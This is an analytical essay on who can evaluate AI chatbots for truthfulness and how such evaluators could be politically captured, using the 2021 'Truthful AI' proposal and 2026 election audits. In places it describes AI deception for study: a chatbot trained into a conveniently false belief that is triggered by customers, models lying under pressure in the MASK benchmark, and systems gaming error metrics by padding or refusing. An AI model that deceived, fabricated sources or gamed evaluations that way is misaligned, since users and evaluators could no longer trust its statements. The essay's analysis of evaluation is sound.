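# Institutions that test AI systems for truthfulness, and how they could be captured by political interests

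## What it means to evaluate the truthfulness of an AI system

Evaluating an AI system's truthfulness means checking whether its statements are true. The systems tested are mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In February 2026, 39 percent of US voters told pollsters they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates or elections, according to *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026). An evaluator is any organization outside the developer that does the checking. It may be a company, a charity, a newsroom, a university group or, in principle, a public authority.

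Shortly before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the start-up Forum AI asked Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash about voting in Pennsylvania. The chatbot gave 3 November as the last day to request a mail-in ballot, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. The state's official calendar, *Nov. 3, 2026, is the General Election*, lists that deadline as 27 October, and a voter who trusted the answer could have applied a week too late. The calendar gives 3 November as the day by which county offices must receive completed ballots, so the chatbot may have mixed up the two deadlines.

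It is not clear who has the standing to rule that answer false. Pennsylvania has authority over the date, but it publishes its calendar to inform voters, not to assess Gemini. Forum AI tested the chatbot, but it is a private company, and Google doesn't have to do more than reply to its findings. Google can correct the answer, but it has an interest in how serious the mistake looks. Checking a date on a government web page is about as easy as such cases get, yet no single body had both the knowledge and the standing to rule on the answer.

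### Four properties that come apart

Complaints about chatbots often fail to distinguish between truthfulness, honesty, accuracy and political neutrality. A system is truthful if its statements are true, whatever it "believes". It is honest if it states only what it believes, whether or not those beliefs are true. Its accuracy is the share of a given set of test questions that it answers correctly. It is politically neutral if it does not favour one political side over another.

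The Pennsylvania deadline shows how truthfulness, accuracy, honesty and neutrality differ. A chatbot whose stored information has the deadline as 3 November, and which gives everyone that date, is honest and neutral, but its answer is false. If the operator (the person or organisation that deploys the system and sets its instructions) orders it to give the state's date instead, the answer is true but not honest, because it contradicts the chatbot's stored information. A chatbot that declines every question about deadlines counts as truthful because it states no falsehoods, but its accuracy is zero. One that gets 49 states right and Pennsylvania wrong scores 98 percent for accuracy, even if someone chose that error on purpose. A chatbot that gives everyone the right date but reminds only one party's supporters to apply early is not neutral, although every statement it makes is true.

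Test results also show that a system can be accurate without being neutral. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports separate scores for four chatbots' accuracy, neutrality and source quality on news questions. ChatGPT was the most accurate, with factual errors in about 9 percent of its responses, against 41 percent for Claude. Yet ChatGPT's neutrality failures leaned left about 16 times more often than right. It agreed with both "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy" when prompted with each claim, while Claude and Gemini engaged with both and endorsed neither. The graders were AI systems that Forum AI had tuned until they matched its experts' consensus 86 percent of the time, so the large gaps deserve more trust than the exact percentages.

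A neutral answer can also mislead. When testers asked Claude in 2024 whether there had been voter fraud in Georgia, it replied that it had no definitive evidence either way and that reasonable people could disagree. Recounts and failed lawsuits had already disproved the fraud claims, and the experts in the test classed the answer as harmful, according to Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says*. Metaxa and Engler point to research in which optimising models for truthfulness produced a left-leaning bias. If that result holds up, evaluators will sometimes have to decide whether to prioritise truthfulness or neutrality.

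### Why truthfulness and not honesty

The fullest early proposal for evaluators of this kind came from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*. The group, most of them at Oxford, called for three things: a clear standard, institutions to judge whether systems meet it, and training methods that produce systems able to meet it. The standard would bind AI systems only, leaving human speech alone, and it would rise as the technology improved. They define the key properties by what must hold for every statement S:

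- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. Honesty alone guarantees nothing about the world.

Evans and colleagues advise against judging AI systems by their honesty, the standard we mostly apply to people, mainly because an outsider cannot easily tell what a system believes. A good method of ascribing beliefs would have to predict how the system behaves when it acts competently, and the beliefs it ascribes would have to correspond to the computations that cause that behaviour. This is very hard to do for an arbitrary system, and a developer who wanted a lying system to pass could build one that nobody can interpret. Honesty is also harder to judge in a system made of many parts, just as a company can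 mislead the public through a spokesperson who sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false.

They also worry about what they call strategic delusion. Suppose a travel firm trains a sales chatbot, rewarding it for every booking and penalising it whenever its statements depart from its beliefs. If saying that a hotel is on the beach sells rooms, the chatbot could win bookings and avoid the penalty by coming to believe it, even though it is false. Training could produce this belief without anyone intending it, or a developer could instil it deliberately, even making it active only when a customer is present. An inspector could catch the falsehood by checking the hotel's location, but not by checking whether the chatbot was honest.

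Evans and colleagues still see a use for honesty tests, because if a system's statements always match its beliefs, its occasional falsehoods are less likely to be ones selected to do harm. But their choice of truthfulness over honesty creates a political problem. An inspector can test for honesty by comparing a system's statements with its own beliefs, whereas a test for truthfulness requires somebody to decide what the facts are, and governments and parties may care a great deal about who that is.

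The standard is also deliberately narrow. It covers false statements but not the misleading use of true ones, and it almost never requires a system to volunteer information. Evans and colleagues hope users can partly make up for this by asking follow-up questions, which they call truthfulness amplification. A user might ask whether a day of independent research would change her mind, or whether a knowledgeable third party would find the conversation misleading. A truthful system must answer truthfully or decline, and declining ought to arouse suspicion. This seems plausible for a user who already has doubts, but a voter who has just received a clear but wrong date has no particular reason to ask.

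### Negligent falsehoods

Because no AI system can avoid every falsehood and no evaluator knows every truth, Evans and colleagues propose that systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. An evaluator has to show only that a statement was too likely to be false, not that it was false, and the acceptable likelihood may vary with the subject. A system is excused if the information available at the time was misleading. Gemini's answer would probably count as negligent, since the state had published the date and a system with web search could have found it. Contested claims, such as the effect of a minimum wage on employment, are much harder to judge.

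The verdict does not depend on why the system made the statement or what happened afterwards. Most law on human falsehood works differently. Rules against defamation, perjury, fraud and false advertising often require an intention to deceive, resulting harm, or both. It is awkward to attribute intention to a chatbot, and harm takes a lot of work to prove. In the Pennsylvania case, someone would have to find a voter who asked Gemini, believed it, applied after 27 October and would otherwise have cast a ballot. Checking the statement itself only requires comparing two dates, which takes a minute. Evans and colleagues expect AI systems to be easier to check than people in other ways too.

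Penalties would rise steeply with the severity of the falsehood. They would fall on the developer or the operator, depending on whose choices caused it. Neither would be penalized if the falsehood came from an outside source that there was good reason to trust.

People would be unlikely to accept such a strict rule for their own speech. Part of the case for imposing it on machines is that a person's freedom to say false things may deserve more protection than a chatbot's. But operators often speak to the public through their chatbots, which complicates this argument. A rule about what a party's campaign chatbot may state also limits, to some degree, what the party may state.

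### Who does what

The 2021 scheme has five roles. A developer builds the system, a certifier tests it before release, an operator (the paper's "principal") deploys it, a user talks to it, and an adjudicator rules on challenged statements. One organisation can fill several roles, and some may be unfilled. In the Pennsylvania case, Google was both developer and operator, and there was no certifier or adjudicator.

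Forum AI conducted a field audit, putting questions to a deployed system as a user would and publishing the results. Evans and colleagues treat field audits as a possible complement to the two main functions, certification and adjudication, and compare them to the work of consumer protection bodies. Each function makes up for some weakness in the others. Certification can stop a bad system before it misleads anyone, but the test questions may not resemble real ones, and the developer might release a different system from the one that passed. Field auditors can catch such a swap. An adjudicator deals with what real users were told, but only after the fact and mostly when somebody complains. The table shows how Evans and colleagues compare certification and adjudication.

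| | Certification | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Comprehensive access to the system before release | A record of the system's statements and their context |
| Technical means | A way to assess how truthful a whole system is | A way to check large numbers of statements for negligent falsehoods |
| Surrounding conditions | Others treat certified systems differently from uncertified ones | Many statements are open to challenge, and someone can punish violations |
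| Institutional means | A guarantee that the released system is the one that passed | The capacity to gather local evidence about a disputed statement |
| Main risks | Certifiers who cannot assess a new design may hold back innovation; someone may abuse the process to demand "brainwashed" systems | Poor rulings may stifle original ideas; someone may capture the process and censor individual claims |

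Some of these requirements look hard to meet now. For instance, adjudication needs a record, but Metaxa and Engler note that the AI-written answers in Google's search results disappear once the user closes the page.

### What exists in late 2026

No body appears to have a general mandate to certify that AI systems are truthful. Metaxa and Engler's August 2026 account of outside scrutiny of chatbots' political answers describes one-off audits, a few monitoring projects and norms that the companies set for themselves, but no certifier.

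The closest existing efforts are mostly field audits by private groups. Forum AI runs NewsBench, a continuing benchmark. Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit, is testing seven chatbots on voters' questions, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Another non-profit, States United, tested ChatGPT and Google AI on election questions for *AI and Elections*. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, examined accuracy, sources and gaps between languages for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). NewsGuard, a disinformation watchdog, prompts chatbots with false news claims to see whether they repeat them. AI Watchman, run by Metaxa and Engler, gives models the same queries every week and records how the responses change, but does not judge whether they are true.

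Two other arrangements involve people with authority over the facts. In the 2024 workshop behind Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, more than 40 state and local election officials and AI experts put 26 questions to five models and judged the answers. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now draws voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local officials. This gives the chatbot a better source but does not settle who checks its answers.

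The private auditors report very different error rates. Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40 percent of answers to election questions, while IFPG found a clear error in 5.1 percent. According to CyberScoop, States United found errors in 6.9 percent of Google AI's answers and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's in 2025, but none in its 2026 follow-up in three states. IFPG, however, found that ChatGPT's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date about one time in ten. The groups tested different sets of chatbots and probably counted errors differently, so all the figures may be sound, but nobody is responsible for reconciling them.

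Developers can also dispute the conditions of a test. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because IFPG had run part of its study through the API, the connection programmers use. IFPG replied that its own comparison found similar results on the web version. Meta and Google had raised much the same objection to the 2024 workshop. A certifier with access to the system as released could settle such disputes, whereas a private auditor can only publish its findings and wait for the developer to respond.

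Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a central institution with power over the standards for true speech has "shades of authoritarianism", and they compare it to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Whoever controlled such an institution could, for example, have it mark accurate statements about a governing party's scandal as false, and the chatbots under its authority would have to drop or hedge those statements.

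## How an evaluator decides that a statement is false

Evans and colleagues divide the decision into four steps. The evaluator splits the text into separate claims, settles what each one means, estimates how likely it is to be false (the "ground truth process"), and asks whether an AI system could have known better. Nobody seems to run the whole procedure yet, but Forum AI's NewsBench does something close to the first three steps, and its results give some idea of how hard those steps are.

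### Splitting the text and settling its meaning

Suppose a chatbot writes that the last day to request a mail-in ballot in Pennsylvania is 3 November, and that county offices must receive completed ballots by the same day. The first claim is false and the second is true, so a single verdict on the whole sentence would be wrong about one of them. The evaluator has to judge the claims separately, but it needs the first to know what "the same day" means in the second. Evans and colleagues would therefore judge each claim in the context of the earlier ones, which can also expose contradictions.

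*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI automates the selection of claims to check. An AI model pulls out everything in a response that might be checkable. Filters then keep only the claims that stand on their own, are specific enough to verify, contain a single assertion and preserve the original meaning. The four chatbots tested made between 11 and 19 such claims per response on average. Error rates depend heavily on whether they are calculated per response or per claim. ChatGPT's was about 9 percent per response and below 1 percent per claim.

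Many claims have more than one meaning. Evans and colleagues give the example of the statement that Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world, which is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest by volume. They propose giving each reading a weight, according to how likely a listener is to take it that way, and an accuracy score between 0 and 1. Suppose that 90 percent of listeners would think of height and 10 percent of volume. The statement's score is then:

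0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

The weight given to each reading of a statement depends on the listener and not on what the system "meant", because the aim is to stop people from being deceived. An evaluator could estimate these weights by asking a sample of people how likely the system would be, if pressed, to say it had intended each reading.

This works well for Everest, but political claims often divide listeners more evenly between interpretations. Suppose a chatbot tells voters that crime has risen under their mayor, in a growing city where the number of offences has gone up but the rate per resident has gone down. If half the listeners think of each measure, the score is 0.5, but it would be quite different for an audience of criminologists. An average can also hide harm. If a million people read a statement that, like the Everest one, scores 0.9 because a tenth of readers interpret it in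 a false sense, 100,000 of them come away with a false belief. That hardly matters when the claim is about a mountain, but a political campaign could choose wording whose less likely interpretation is damaging.

Whoever sets the weights strongly influences the verdict. Evans and colleagues suggest interpreting a statement separately from judging whether it is true, so that all the evaluators judge the same claim and outsiders can see which step decided the outcome.

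### Estimating how likely a claim is to be false

The accuracy score of a clear claim is the probability that it is true. For a vague claim, such as "it will happen around 2pm", the score is a looser measure of how close the claim is to the truth. The score a claim needs to pass depends partly on how confident the system sounded. A claim that is more likely true than false may still fail if the system presented it as certain.

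NewsBench is more lenient than the 2021 proposal. Its raters mark a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it, and they count ambiguous or legitimately disputed claims as true. A claim that experts think is 60 percent likely to be false, but that no source refutes, would pass NewsBench. It would probably fail under the 2021 proposal if the chatbot had stated it flatly. The NewsBench rule makes raters less likely to mark a true claim as false, but it also lets some confident guesses through. NewsBench's raters judge a claim by what was known when the chatbot answered, whereas Evans and colleagues let the ground truth process use everything discovered since, and consider what the system could have known only when they assess negligence.

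Human judges don't agree with each other especially well. The table gives some results as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Source | What the raters judged | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Wilde and colleagues | Whether a claim in a chatbot's answer was true | 0.39 |
| Wilde and colleagues | Whether a chatbot's answer was politically neutral | 0.72 |
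| Wilde and colleagues | What type of source a chatbot had cited | 0.83 |
| *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* | Whether a political claim was true | 0.64 |

The figure of 0.39 comes from about 300 claims, each judged independently by at least two specialists with fact-checking experience. With a sample of that size, the true value could plausibly be between 0.26 and 0.51. The specialists mostly agreed on the facts but differed over how strictly to apply the standard. For instance, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Specialists can read the same speeches and resolutions and still disagree about whether "most" is accurate.

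The higher figure for political claims comes from *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (2020), in which two annotators judged each claim. Both worked from the same written ruling on the claim, whereas NewsBench's raters had to find their own evidence, which probably explains much of the difference. Evidence also seems to help laypeople agree. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), participants rated items from 1 (not misleading) to 7 (false or extremely misleading). Those who had looked at evidence agreed on one of the two extremes much more often than those who hadn't.

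Fact-checking organisations deal with disagreement by deciding as a group. According to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), editors and reporters at PolitiFact, which checks US politicians, agree on a rating from a six-level scale. At RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia, three experts check a statement and the whole team decides the verdict. The single verdict that results may not show how divided the group was.

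Members of a panel can also agree on a wrong answer. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that Forum AI's automated judge had marked false and its human experts had marked true. In 60 percent of these cases, the automated judge was right or the claim was genuinely ambiguous. One response had said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Wilde and colleagues don't separate the experts' mistakes from the ambiguous cases, so the figure shouldn't count as an error rate, but it suggests that experts let small overstatements pass.

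With agreement this low, the verdict on a borderline claim depends heavily on who judges it. This is a good reason to penalize only claims that nearly every judge would call false, as Evans and colleagues recommend for other reasons.

### Contested claims and caveats

More checking doesn't help with some questions. For example, informed people disagree about whether minimum wage laws reduce employment, and each side can be confident without making any obvious mistake. Evans and colleagues suggest that the evaluator should penalise overconfidence on such questions rather than try to settle them. A chatbot makes a negligent statement if it flatly says that a high minimum wage reduces employment, or flatly says that it doesn't. It may say that minimum wage laws do not seem to reduce employment much in most places, provided it adds that many people read the evidence differently.

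A statement can give a probability and still count as confident. If a chatbot said that it had weighed all the evidence and that the chance of job losses was exactly 72 percent, it would discourage the user from looking further. The rule favours statements that send people to other sources.

Even under this rule, a chatbot can report surveys of economists on the minimum wage or summarise the main arguments about it, since an evaluator can check both. It may also disagree with a settled consensus if it acknowledges that it is doing so. Evans and colleagues would let a chatbot say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it adds that almost every scientist disagrees. They want room for unpopular views because the evaluators will sometimes be wrong, and somebody has to be able to point this out. Allowing these views also gives some protection against censorship.

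One objection is that if caveats protect developers from penalties, developers will attach them to everything, and users will skip them as they skip terms of service. Evans and colleagues reply that people see terms of service once but would see caveats all day, and would be irritated enough to switch to systems that used fewer, so developers would cut back. This prediction seems to depend on the penalties, because developers will keep the caveats if a false statement costs them far more than an annoyed user does.

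An evaluator has to judge a caveat as a claim in its own right, because a caveat can also be false. Claude's 2024 answer about voter fraud in Georgia sounded suitably modest, but it wrongly suggested that the evidence was inconclusive. An evaluator that accepted every hedged answer would have missed this error.

A skilled deceiver may also be able to mislead people without breaking the rule. For example, a campaign's chatbot could answer questions about the minimum wage by describing five real studies, all favourable to its candidate, with a polite caveat after each one. Every statement would pass, but the voter would still get a lopsided picture. Evans and colleagues suggest requiring a system to state the consensus view whenever it contradicts that view. That would help with the shape of the Earth, but there is no consensus on the minimum wage. Follow-up questions could expose the slant,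 but only if the voter is already suspicious enough to ask them.

### Neutrality as an alternative

An evaluator might instead check only that a chatbot treats both sides equally. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on how chatbots handle politics, notes that some people consider neutrality an ill-posed and potentially harmful goal. An ill-posed problem has no definite solution, and neutrality may be one. On the minimum wage, for example, a chatbot could give equal space to the two main US parties, divide the space according to how many economists hold each view, or include positions that are common in other countries. Each choice looks slanted by the standards of the others. Developers have already made different choices, and the primer contrasts Anthropic's aim of "political even-handedness" with OpenAI's emphasis on objectivity. Neutrality becomes harmful where the evidence is one-sided, as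 it was in Georgia.

Wilde and colleagues accept much of this. They say that no set of rules fully resolves what neutrality means, and claim only to measure "approximate neutrality". Their raters first classify the question. The chatbot should correct a loaded premise without overcorrecting, and should give a balanced answer to a question about values. Raters agreed with one another far more when following these rules (0.72) than when judging whether claims were true (0.39).

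Neutrality can be defined precisely enough to measure, but the rules that define it could still be slanted, since people can apply slanted rules very consistently. Outsiders can't easily check NewsBench for a slant because its full flowcharts are proprietary, and its measure of political lean covers only left and right in the United States. A neutrality score seems useful alongside a truthfulness score but can't replace it, since a neutral answer can still be false.

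### Deciding whether the error was negligent

Once the evaluator has decided that a claim is too likely to be false, it has to ask whether an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The system may have lacked the information or the ability. For information, the evaluator considers what the system could easily have looked up and what its developer or operator should have given it. For ability, the evaluator can't go by the particular system, since a company could then escape blame by deploying one that was weak or seemed weak. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest two ways to compare it with other systems.

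One way to decide whether a false statement was negligent is to put similar systems in the same situation and compare their answers. Suppose a chatbot that sells hats claims that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the part called UVB. The claim was negligent if nearly all other sales chatbots would say something more accurate about the hats or admit that they didn't know. This test needs many comparable systems, so it works badly in new fields and in niches where one product dominates. It also fails if every hat seller's chatbot has the same incentive to exaggerate. The evaluator could build its own hat-selling chatbot for comparison, but doing this for many trades would be expensive, and somebody would have to decide how hard the chatbot should try to sell hats.

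The other test uses accuracy scores. The evaluators score the claim, and so does a benchmark group of AI systems with capped computing power, which developers have trained to predict the evaluators' scores. The claim is negligent only if both scores fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the evaluators give a score of 0.02 to the ballot deadline Gemini stated. If the benchmark group gives it 0.1, the answer was negligent. If the group gives it 0.8, the answer was false but not negligent, because AI systems at the time apparently couldn't tell it was false.

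Probabilities need an exception. If the evaluators put the chance of some event at 30 percent and the benchmark group puts it at 70 percent, a chatbot that said 50 percent was closer to the evaluators' estimate than the benchmark group was, so it would be odd to penalize it.

The benchmark systems don't need the specific skills of the system being tested, such as selling hats, so one group can serve many fields. The evaluator can also tighten the standard over time by raising the threshold or adding newer systems. But Evans and colleagues suspect that people will find it harder to score single statements consistently than to say which of two statements is more accurate. NewsBench's raters disagreed even though they only had to choose between true and false, which suggests that this concern is justified.

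Both tests work poorly when all AI systems make the same error. Suppose every chatbot has learned the wrong ballot deadline from a popular but outdated web page. The comparison finds no system that does better, and the benchmark group gives the wrong date a high score, so every chatbot passes both tests. That would be fair if no AI system could have found the mistake, but the right date was on the state's website all along. Every developer was careless in the same way, and the tests miss this because they measure what AI systems actually do, whereas negligence is defined by what they could feasibly do.

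An evaluator could narrow this gap by giving its benchmark systems better sources and more time than ordinary chatbots get. This would hold commercial products to a standard that none of them yet meets, and developers would no doubt complain. Their complaint wouldn't be very convincing for something like an election deadline, which takes seconds to check on the official page.

### Systems that know more than the evaluator

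The procedure assumes that evaluators can work out what is likely to be true. In 2021, Evans and colleagues thought this assumption was safe for the time being, because a group of human experts with enough time and money could outperform AI on almost all questions. They expected that to change eventually, and evaluators can no longer rely on experts outperforming AI in research mathematics.

The trouble was already visible in February 2026, when OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). The experts who set the problems knew the answers, so they still had an advantage over the model. Even so, Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts rejected one proof OpenAI had been confident in, while at least five of the others looked correct.

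OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. It says that it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) instead credits outside experts with spotting the error behind the withdrawals.

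Mathematicians can still check these proofs in principle, since following an argument is usually easier than finding it, but checking takes a long time. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and warned that acceptance of the results would take time. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* describes another mathematician who tried to read a manuscript about one of his favourite problems and found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it as a journal referee. An evaluator that needed a verdict within a month would in practice be unable to judge the system's proofs for itself.

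About 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. For these, the evaluator can know that the logic holds without following the argument. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to turn out correct or fixable, but worries about serious errors among the majority of proofs that lack a Lean check.

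Lean doesn't remove the problem of interpretation, however, because someone still has to check whether the proof in the code is the proof in the paper. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean version alongside the written paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that Lemma 8.6 of the written proof claims a stronger result than the corresponding Lean code establishes. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but not in the way the paper describes, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

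Asking another AI system may not help much. 24tv.ua reports that the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, about one of the prominent October results, and it dismissed the result as a serious hallucination. It may have been right, but a weaker system might reject anything sufficiently new, whether true or false. A benchmark group of such systems would give low scores to real discoveries, so its low score on a false claim would not be evidence of negligence.

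Evans and colleagues foresaw a dilemma over claims that the evaluator can't verify. If it penalises them, users lose the benefit of the system's superior knowledge, and if it accepts them, the system can lie freely. OpenAI is withholding one of its unverified results, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory (part of the mathematics behind particle physics), while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, and until then nobody else can check it.

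OpenAI published the October manuscripts with a warning that they were raw research data and that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. The caveat rule would probably allow this, but a general warning about hundreds of manuscripts didn't let readers identify the three with the sign error. Marking which results have a Lean proof is much more useful because readers then learn something about each result.

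Most claims that matter in politics can't be checked the way the software Lean checks a mathematical proof. Human evaluators can still check a ballot deadline or a quotation. They can also test some claims that go beyond their own knowledge, by running an experiment or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. But if an AI system came to understand the effects of a tax change better than any economist, an evaluator would have little to compare its statements with. Evans and colleagues suggest either checking that developers trained the system by a method known to produce truthfulness, or using AI systems that are already trusted to judge the others. Both require a way of making a system truthful on questions that humans can't check. The simplest approach would be to train a system to tell the truth where people can check and hope it continues to do so where they can't, but Evans and colleagues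 consider it very unclear whether it would.

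## Testing a system before release

Certification assesses a whole system rather than single statements. Before a developer released a chatbot, a certifier would collect thousands of its answers, grade them and decide whether negligent falsehoods were rare and mild enough. No country appears to require a truthfulness certificate, though China makes chatbots pass a political test before release. Most of the techniques a certifier would need already exist in benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers and companies use to compare AI models.

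### From access to certificate

To measure how often a system states falsehoods, a certifier only needs to ask it questions and read the answers. Finding out whether its training rewarded lying requires much more access, because the certifier has to see how the developer trained it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks audits of AI companies on four levels, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level. It places the best current audits on the lowest level. Only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. The paper is about safety and security, but a truthfulness certifier would face the same problem, so a certificate issued today would depend partly on the developer's word.

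The certifier then chooses the questions and sets the conditions, such as whether the system can search the web and whose instructions it runs under. A chatbot may do well on general knowledge and badly on voting deadlines, so leaving a subject out can decide the result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the criteria themselves instead of confirming tests the company picked. They would let the company correct factual errors in the findings, but not influence the conclusions.

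The certifier grades each answer using the procedure for single statements. There are too many answers to grade by hand, so it needs an automated judge (an AI system that grades another system's answers) for most of them. The certifier then compares the result with a threshold, which should depend on how the system will be used. An error rate that is tolerable in a chatbot that recommends films would be alarming in one that advises voters.

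If the system passes, users still need to know that the chatbot in front of them is the one the certifier tested. Computer scientists call proof of this "remote attestation". In 2021, Evans and colleagues knew of no general way to provide it without trusting some of the hardware or software involved. A third party could run the system on its own machines and vouch for it. A cheaper option is to audit companies occasionally and withdraw the certificate from any that have swapped systems. A user's software could then check automatically that a company runs the chatbot, that a well-known certifier has approved one of its systems, and that the company has never lost a certificate. These checks would provide strong evidence, but not proof, that the chatbot is the certified one. Brundage and colleagues say that findings should include the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions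 no longer hold.

### How often a system states falsehoods

The most direct measure is the average rate of negligent falsehoods over a large set of questions. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers over 20 conversations, with ten claims in each answer, and 20 of the 1,000 claims are negligent falsehoods. The rate is 0.02 per claim, 0.2 per answer or 1 per conversation, depending on what the certifier divides by. Each choice gives the developer a way to improve the figure without removing any falsehoods.

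| Divided by | Falsehoods per 100 | How a developer could lower the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2 | Add obviously true claims to every answer |
| Answers | 20 | Break long answers into several short ones |
| Conversations | 100 | End conversations early, so that users start new ones |

Evans and colleagues point out that a system can improve its score by padding its answers with obvious truths, and they suggest combining several measures. This helps because padding doesn't change the rate of falsehoods per answer. But a system can improve all three rates by refusing difficult questions, so the certifier also has to record how often it declines.

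A plain count treats a slight exaggeration and a flat lie as equals. Averaging the accuracy scores isn't enough to fix this, because many half-truths can still outweigh a clear lie. Evans and colleagues suggest measuring how false each claim is by

(1 − accuracy)^a

where a higher value of *a* gives more weight to severe falsehoods. Take ten half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 each, and one flat lie with an accuracy of 0:

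| Value of *a* | Ten half-truths | One flat lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 × 0.5⁴ = 0.625 | 1 |

With *a* at 4, it takes 16 half-truths to match one lie. The choice of *a* is partly political, because political claims are often half-truths, like the one about crime rising under a mayor. A certifier that sets *a* high will barely penalise a chatbot that constantly repeats such claims. If the certifier sets *a* low, it may penalise a chatbot with many small inaccuracies more than a chatbot that occasionally invents a scandal.

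Measuring a low rate takes a surprisingly large test. If a system states one falsehood per 1,000 answers, the chance that it gets through 3,000 answers without any is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A certifier that finds no falsehood in 3,000 answers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. Estimating the rate precisely takes far more. To measure a rate of 0.1 percent to within a fifth (that is, between 0.08 and 0.12 percent) with the same confidence, the certifier needs

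1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0002² ≈ 96,000 answers

and would expect only about 96 falsehoods among them. Even this assumes that the answers are independent. A chatbot that makes a mistake early in a conversation may well repeat it, and then the certifier needs a larger sample still.

A small test is also unfair to good systems. Suppose the certificate requires 3,000 answers without a falsehood, which is meant to exclude systems that state one falsehood in 1,000 answers. A system with half that rate would fail 78 percent of the time, and its developer would understandably want to try again. But if developers can retake the test with fresh questions, a system that states one falsehood in 1,000 answers has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The certifier therefore has to count every attempt, including those made with other certifiers. Brundage and colleagues want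 standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

### Looking for the worst case

An average can miss a rare but serious lie. A chatbot might be truthful about everything except one candidate's criminal record, which comes up in one question out of 100,000. A random test of 3,000 questions has only a 3 percent chance of including a question about the record. The certifier therefore has to search for such lies deliberately, which Evans and colleagues call worst-case analysis. People or AI systems write questions designed to draw out the most severe falsehoods, perhaps using tools that examine the tested system's internal workings.

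Requiring that the search find no negligent falsehoods would probably be too strict. Systems built like today's behave erratically on some inputs, and a falsehood there would often count as negligent because most other systems would have answered that question correctly. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest requiring only that a system never lie to defend an earlier mistake.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly gives 3 November as the last day to request a mail-in ballot in Pennsylvania. The certifier could ask for its source, ask when counties must receive completed ballots, and then show it the state's calendar. The chatbot passes if it gives its best guess each time and drops the wrong date when shown the calendar. It fails if it invents a web page to support the date. An algorithm could ask these follow-up questions on many topics. A system could pass this test by giving in whenever anybody contradicts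 it, so the certifier should also challenge true answers and check that the system sticks to them.

The nearest existing test is probably the one in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), although it measures honesty rather than truthfulness. The test uses a prompt to pressure a model to lie. It also asks about the same fact three times without pressure, to find out what the model believes, and then classifies the answer given under pressure as honest, evasive or a lie. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the set has more than 1,500 examples in six categories, one of which tests whether a model will stand by a falsehood it has already stated. Even leading models lied readily under pressure. MASK can't replace a truthfulness test, but it can help to show whether a system's falsehoods are mistakes or lies.

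If a system gives probabilities, a certifier can also check its calibration, meaning how closely those probabilities match how often the statements are true. For example, about 70 percent of the statements to which a calibrated system gives a 70 percent probability are true. This check catches habitual overconfidence, which the rule against negligent falsehoods may miss because it covers only probabilities that are clearly wrong.

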